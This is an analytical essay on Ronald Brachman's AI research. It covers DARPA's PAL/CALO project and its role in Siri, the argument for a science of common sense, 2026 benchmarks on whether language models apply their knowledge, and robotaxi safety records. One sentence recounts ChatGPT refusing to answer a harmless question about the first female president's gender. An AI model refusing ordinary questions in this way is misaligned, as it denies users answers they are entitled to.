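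Bill Mark, CALO's principal investigator, told Xconomy for *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that learning was essential because putting all the necessary knowledge into a system by hand is an enormous burden, and the knowledge soon goes out of date. AT&T's engineers had accepted that burden with PROSE, but they were describing a fixed catalog of parts, whereas an assistant has to know about one person's colleagues, projects and habits. DARPA chose office work as the subject because the team included about 20 universities, and everyone on it knew what an office was like.

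CALO was supposed to learn its user's preferences, how to carry out tasks, and which people, documents and meetings belonged to which project. A 2013 HuffPost history of Siri gives an example. If a colleague dropped out shortly before a meeting, CALO could use what it knew about that person's role to decide whether to cancel. It could then find a new time, send invitations and book a room. If the meeting went ahead, CALO could gather and rank the relevant documents, and afterwards produce a transcript and a list of the tasks people had agreed to do.

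At the time, researchers usually tested learning programs on a fixed set of data, but CALO's components had to learn while they worked, from whatever information came in. Each year DARPA measured how much the whole system's performance had improved after a week of learning, and used the result to help decide whether to continue the project. The test was well chosen because programmers could not pass it just by building in more knowledge beforehand.

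Published accounts contain much less about the results. Brachman, Gunning and Burke call preparing for the tests "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", though they say it led to new insights. They give no scores. HuffPost, which also gives no numbers, calls CALO "a scientific triumph" that showed a machine could learn from its own experience. *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems*, a paper on SRI's experience with a meeting scheduler that learned, reports that it is hard to collect enough data on how well any such assistant learns until people are using a finished version. Some members of the CALO team used the full system every day, but it was too rough to install in ordinary offices.

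Reflection got less attention than the diagram suggested. In 2004 Gunning listed it among five topics that the two teams were not fully covering, and he asked how a system could know that it was in a new situation. PAL therefore seriously tested how to join perception, dialogue, reasoning and learning, but it only weakly tested reflection, the part that Brachman thought most important for handling surprises.

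### What Siri took from CALO

Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that PAL "produced Apple's Siri", the voice assistant that reached the iPhone in 2011. SRI, which also has a stake in this history, gives different accounts on two of its own pages. *Siri* says the technology came from CALO and from joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university, while *75 Years of Innovation: Siri* says only that the DARPA program influenced Siri. An outside publication, MIT Technology Review, described the app in *Apple Expected to Acquire Siri* (2010) as built on research done for CALO.

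The most detailed accounts trace Siri to two projects, CALO and Vanguard. While CALO was running, Mark and his SRI colleague Norman Winarsky started Vanguard, a separate study, to find out why phone companies were earning so little from data services. They concluded that the services were too hard to use. Mark told Xconomy that they "took the CALO concept of an office assistant" and combined it with the need for help on mobile phones. Vanguard had also built its own prototype assistant, which could do less than CALO but was more practical. The Vanguard prototype impressed Dag Kittlaus, then a manager at Motorola and later Siri's chief executive.

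Besides the idea for Siri, CALO supplied one of the startup's three founders, Adam Cheyer, who had been the project's chief architect. In an account printed alongside Brachman, Gunning and Burke's article, Cheyer says the startup's technical foundation was Active Ontologies, a lightweight tool for connecting AI components that had grown out of CALO. US law also allowed SRI to license software from the government-funded project to the new company.

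Siri used only part of the CALO system and launched without its most distinctive feature, the ability to learn. The founders planned to add that later, according to HuffPost. The app, released in February 2010, interpreted requests using a model of everyday things, in which a restaurant, for example, has an address, a cuisine and a price range. It then used some of 42 web services to answer the request or make a booking. Apple bought the company within three months. Before relaunching Siri in October 2011, Apple disconnected most of those services and added spoken answers and more languages, which took Siri further from CALO.

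PAL helped lead to Siri, but saying it "produced" Siri is too strong. Siri is also weaker evidence for Brachman's position than it seems. It showed that combining speech recognition, language interpretation and web services could make a product that people wanted. But passing requests to outside services is ordinary software integration, which Brachman and his co-authors consider inadequate for general intelligence. The deeper kind of integration, with learning in every part, remained in the laboratory.

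### Integration or specialization

Brachman's own history of DARPA's projects contains much of the evidence against his argument for building whole systems. He and his co-authors concede that most successful AI systems center on one capability, with the other components in supporting roles. The Pilot's Associate never entered service. Its successor in the 1990s, the command system Command Post of the Future, did reach the Army, but only after its developers had dropped the heavier knowledge-based components, along with gesture and speech technology, which wasn't ready. This suggests that weak components had been holding the whole systems back, in which case the specialists working on those components were doing the most useful work.

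Self-driving vehicles fit the same pattern. In the late 1980s, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle completed about 75 percent of its cross-country test runs, at up to 5 kilometers an hour, before the agency canceled it. Researchers then worked on separate technologies for a decade and a half. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for driving 142 miles across the desert, and none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. A year later Stanford's car, Stanley, won a race over 132 miles. The team credited machine learning and extensive testing, and its software had no long-term symbolic planning. Better components made the victory possible, but the prize for a complete vehicle gave the teams a reason to combine them, and they then progressed very quickly. The case supports Brachman's view that a sponsor can get researchers to build whole systems, but also his critics' view that this is worth trying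 only once the components are good enough.

The personal assistants of 2025 and 2026 present a harder problem for him. They run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and often on images and sound. Developers connect such a model to tools such as a web browser, calendar and email account, and the model selects which to use. It can hold a conversation, interpret a photograph, write a program and plan an errand, although nobody designed separate reactive, deliberative and reflective processes for it. The methods came largely from machine learning, one of the specialties whose separation had worried Brachman. In 2002 he predicted that, if IPTO succeeded, people and computers would work in close partnership within one or two dozen years, between 2014 and 2026. Capable assistants did arrive in that period, but they were developed in a way his office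 had not planned.

This counts more against his view of how research should proceed than against his view of intelligence. A field divided into specialties did produce systems with a broad range of abilities, but those abilities are useful because they work together inside one model. Brachman, Gunning and Burke had written that an intelligent system might not have separable parts, and that perception, reasoning and learning would be entirely intertwined, which describes a language model better than it describes CALO.

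A defender of Brachman's view could reply that the model is still not a complete assistant. In most products its training ends before anyone uses it, so it does not improve between day one and day two unless developers give it a separate memory. On a long task it also needs some way to keep track of its plan, check its work and detect when it is stuck. Developers now build all of these around the model, and the result looks much like the IPTO diagram. Brachman called for a cognitive architecture again in a 2022 paper with Levesque. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the additions are often very simple and a better model may need less help of this kind. A memory, for example, may be just a file of notes that the model writes and rereads.

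Researchers could settle the matter with a test modeled on PAL's yearly one. They would build two assistants on the same language model, one with only tools and the other with tools, memory, planning and self-monitoring. They would give both a set of unfamiliar tasks on the first day and again after a week with the same user, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If Brachman is right, the second assistant should keep its lead as models improve, because better parts still need coordinating. If the lead disappears, the architecture was only making up for weak models. A third assistant, with the same parts as the second but no shared record of goals and beliefs, would show whether the parts need the deeper integration that the Lockheed team had to invent or whether ordinary software connections are enough.

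## The case for a science of common sense

At DARPA, Brachman expected machines to handle surprises mainly by stopping to examine their own reasoning. Two decades later, he and Levesque argued that people usually rely on something quicker, which they called common sense. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022), they complained that AI researchers had never studied it as a whole. In their book *Machines like Us*, published the same year, they also proposed a way to build it.

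### Expertise, routine and common sense

Brachman and Levesque argue that AI's greatest successes are forms of expertise, such as playing Go, recognizing faces or diagnosing infectious diseases. Expertise is brittle, as Gunning had said of car navigation systems, and they think this is as true of neural networks trained on huge amounts of data as of the hand-built expert systems of the 1980s. A chess program can manage with expertise alone because its whole world is a chessboard, but a self-driving car on a public road cannot.

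Much of people's day is routine, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work, but unexpected things often interrupt it. People usually cope by remembering a similar case and adapting it. They turn to slow, careful analysis only if that fails. Common sense therefore comes between habit and analysis. It doesn't fit neatly into either of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two categories of fast, intuitive thinking and slow, methodical thinking. In an interview for TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman preferred the account of another psychologist, Kenneth Hammond, who put common sense in the middle of a continuum between the two.

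Brachman and Levesque define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. By this definition, common sense requires more than a store of facts.

Brachman and Levesque make this complaint about Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows but nobody bothers to say, such as that people who die stay dead. Cyc has millions of these facts and rules, and by 2019 it had more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules to combine them. Brachman and Levesque value the knowledge but call the system "just a fancy calculator". Their example is an article in which Lenat described Cyc's inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. Lenat supplied the question and decided what the system should do with it. Cyc produced conclusions, but it had no goals or history that made them matter, and it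 did not use them to decide what to do next.

A driver in trouble has nobody to pose the question to him. He has to notice that something is wrong, think of the few relevant facts among millions, and stop thinking soon enough to act. Adding facts does not help with any of this, and it may make the relevant ones harder to find. The criticism is less damaging to Cyc than it sounds, because a larger program could notice the problem and query Cyc, although that larger program was still missing. Levesque and Brachman had imagined such an arrangement in 1985, in which a robot queries its knowledge base to find out where the umbrella is.

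They propose five areas of study:

- Knowledge: how a system should store experiences, rules of thumb and exceptions so that the right ones come to mind when it needs them.
- Reasoning: how it can reach plausible conclusions quickly, often by analogy, and exactly which conclusions it will miss.
- Architecture: what should set common sense going, how it should work with perception and goals, and when it should give way to deeper analysis.
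- Learning: how a machine could learn general knowledge of the kind in Cyc, and also learn how to use it.
- Explanation and advice-taking: how a system can account for its actions and accept correction from others.

Much of this continues Brachman's earlier work. The demand to know what a reasoner will miss goes back to the disputes over KL-ONE's successors, and the questions about architecture go back to his time at DARPA. The proposal also has a large gap, because Brachman and Levesque list "appropriate tests for the presence of common sense" among the open questions. Without an agreed test, it is hard to see what would refute their claim that no AI system has much common sense.

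### The design in *Machines like Us*

The book's central proposal is that a machine should represent everyday knowledge in symbols and reason by operating on them. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022) explains that this knowledge consists of a world model, which describes the current state of things, and a conceptual model, which holds generalizations about kinds of things. According to Kautz, the generalizations include what is typical. For instance, a birthday party usually takes place near the person's birthday, but the system can also record that Sarah had hers a month late. Typical facts, which KL-ONE had left for later, are central to the book's approach.

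In one example from the book, a self-driving car on its way to a store stops at a red light, which is still red five minutes later. The car needs an explanation before it can repair its plan. If the light is broken, it can make a U-turn and cross at the next intersection. If it detects a marching band and the date is July 4, the street is probably closed for a parade, so it needs either a different store or a route that avoids the parade.

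Kautz found the example thought-provoking but the reasoning method inadequate. A light can stay red for an unlimited number of reasons, and the system has to pick the most likely one. Kautz argued that this requires probabilities. Without them, programmers would need an astronomical number of rules to choose between every pair of competing explanations in every circumstance. He preferred Bayesian networks, which represent how likely events are given other events. The objection is serious because choosing a good explanation quickly is what common sense is supposed to do.

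He had much more praise for the chapters on what a machine has to know about objects, time, causes and other minds, which he thought were the most valuable in the book. Almost nobody in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, had attempted such an account. TechTalks also liked the book, though it noted that the proposal was still a hypothesis. Brachman agreed and told the site that later work could disprove it. He did not know whether people should write the knowledge in by hand or have a machine learn it, and he was happy to leave perception to neural networks.

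### What language models learned without it

*Machines like Us* appeared six months before ChatGPT, and large language models soon became the best argument against it. Developers trained them to predict text on an enormous scale, without first defining common sense or founding a science of it. Much of that text is about people dealing with ordinary life. The models learned commonsense facts from it, and also something about when people use those facts, which Cyc's builders never managed to write down. A user can describe a stuck traffic light in a sentence, without listing any relevant facts, and get sensible suggestions.

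Test scores support this argument. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a benchmark of questions about space, time and social situations that people find fairly easy, though some are trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on it, according to SimpleBench, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7 percent. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent. Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9 percent in June 2026, and Tabbit gives 86.6 percent for its successor, Fable 5.1. The human sample is too small for the three-point lead to be meaningful, but models have closed a gap of more than 40 points in about two years.

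Brachman has softened his position on this. Soon after ChatGPT's release he called it "quite amazing in some ways", but complained that it had refused to state the gender of the first female president because it could not predict who she would be. In his May 2024 interview with the Institute for Experiential AI, he accepted that ChatGPT and Cyc had both shown commonsense reasoning in limited ways. He said it was "not inconceivable" that a purely neural system could achieve common sense, though he expected current ones to need help from other technology with reasoning and planning.

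In the same interview, he still maintained that common sense is about sensible behavior overall and that answering isolated questions is not enough, so even a perfect score on a multiple-choice test would not satisfy him. He had made the same criticism of Cyc.

### Tests of using what a model knows

Several tests from 2026 come closer to measuring the difference between having knowledge and using it. Many grew out of a question from the company Opper AI, which asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most of the models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

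*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined the mistake in seven models with downloadable weights, which made it possible to measure exactly how strongly each preferred "walk" to "drive". With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. Driving is the right answer at any distance, but all seven models favored walking more as the distance shrank, just as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted their preferences toward driving, but only as one factor weighed against distance.

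*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions of 20 types. One question was whether to google a fix for a dead internet connection or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3 percent right, and GPT-4o got 39.7 percent. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o, which supports the argument from scale. But the eight models averaged only 40 percent on questions like the car wash one. Opus answered 74 percent of the questions correctly on every run, so some of its successes were partly luck. Even the 74 percent is generous, because Tang reports ten runs per question, but the scores and the reported total of 300 responses per model fit only three, which gave Opus fewer chances to fail. The study had no formal human baseline.

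The most direct evidence comes from Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models passed less than 30 percent. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had fooled a strong model.

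When Wu and colleagues took away the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. In those cases, the models had the knowledge but did not apply it when it mattered, which is almost exactly the distinction Brachman and Levesque draw. But Wu and colleagues also closed much of the gap just by changing the prompt, without retraining or a new architecture, so this kind of failure, at least, may not require the new science that Brachman and Levesque propose.

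More reasoning does not reliably help either. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared ordinary language models with ones trained to reason at length before answering. People often draw conclusions that strict logic does not support. If someone says "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn", most people assume that an unmowed lawn means no pay. The reasoning models often did worse on inferences of this kind, and some ordinary models, when prompted to work step by step, beat comparable reasoning models. Brachman told TechTalks in 2022 that researchers combining neural networks with symbolic methods were overlooking the difference between common sense and methodical reasoning, and this result suggests he was right that the difference matters.

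Older benchmarks are a poor guide to this. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four standard commonsense tests and eight other tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge. After accounting for general ability and model size, the standard scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks, chiefly tracking false beliefs and judging whether physical events are plausible. They were poor predictors of how well models understood sarcasm. The models were fairly small and mostly old, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems, but it shows that Brachman and Levesque were right to treat testing as an unsolved problem.

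### Reasons, advice and autonomy

Brachman and Levesque are interested in common sense partly for reasons of safety. Brachman told TechTalks that people make mistakes but rarely bizarre ones, and that this predictability lets others trust them. A machine without common sense can fail in ways that nobody foresees or can explain afterwards. The two therefore argue that a system that acts on its own must be able to give reasons for its actions and take advice, and that nobody should deploy a supposedly autonomous system without common sense. Brachman applies this rule to any system that could do harm without direct human oversight, including financial harm and harm from misunderstandings.

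In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque added the condition that a system's principles have to "actually guide the behavior in the right way", since reciting the right ones when asked is not enough. Current chatbots produce reasons fluently, so the main test is whether those reasons guide their behavior. Some models clearly fail it. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went along with an impossible request 86.2 percent of the time even after recognizing the problem.

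Advice-taking has changed more. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Brachman complained that nobody could tell a neural network that a town bans right turns, or that a particular traffic light behaves strangely. Users now routinely type such advice into language models. In 2024 he put his objection more carefully, arguing that to take advice properly, a system must find and change the specific belief that the advice concerns. He could not see how current networks would do that. His requirement may be stricter than necessary, since a model can often follow an instruction without anyone locating a belief inside it. But in the comparison of reasoning models, extra instructions gave only limited control over how the models reasoned.

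In these four interviews, the latest from May 2024, Brachman warns of accidents and bad decisions by systems that people have trusted too early. He does not discuss whether AI could cause human extinction or how governments should regulate it.

### Self-driving cars

Brachman and Levesque's favorite example is the self-driving car. In a May 2022 article, *We Can't Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense*, they argued that cars must learn to think like humans before people can rely on them. Levesque likes to imagine a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble. A driver who has never seen this would still know at once that it is harmless. A 2023 accident in San Francisco showed how serious the problem can be. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise, which then dragged her about 20 feet because it failed to recognize that she was caught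 underneath. Cruise recalled its entire fleet after the accident.

The record since then is much better than they led readers to expect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records, while other robots still struggle in unstructured settings. Waymo, Google's sister company, published its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

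This is strong evidence against the rule that no autonomous system should be deployed unless it has common sense. If Waymo's cars lack common sense, following the rule would have kept them off the road and led to more injuries. If they have it, their engineers gave it to them without the new science. The figure fits the first step of the authors' argument better. Many crashes come from ordinary lapses such as inattention or tiredness, and a machine with enough expertise can avoid those without understanding squirrels or parades.

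In the fall of 2026, however, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The incident supports Brachman and Levesque's argument about brittleness, since a human driver who sees police blocking the road knows that it is closed, whatever the map shows. It also matters that several cars made the mistake, because cars running the same software can fail in the same way. But Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incident is evidence that the cars can fail strangely, but not that such failures are deadly.

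California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Restricting the cars only where they have shown a weakness is more selective than the authors' rule. The injury figures already include whatever rare situations the cars met up to June, so failures like the one at the closure would have to become much more common, or much more harmful, to cancel out the advantage.
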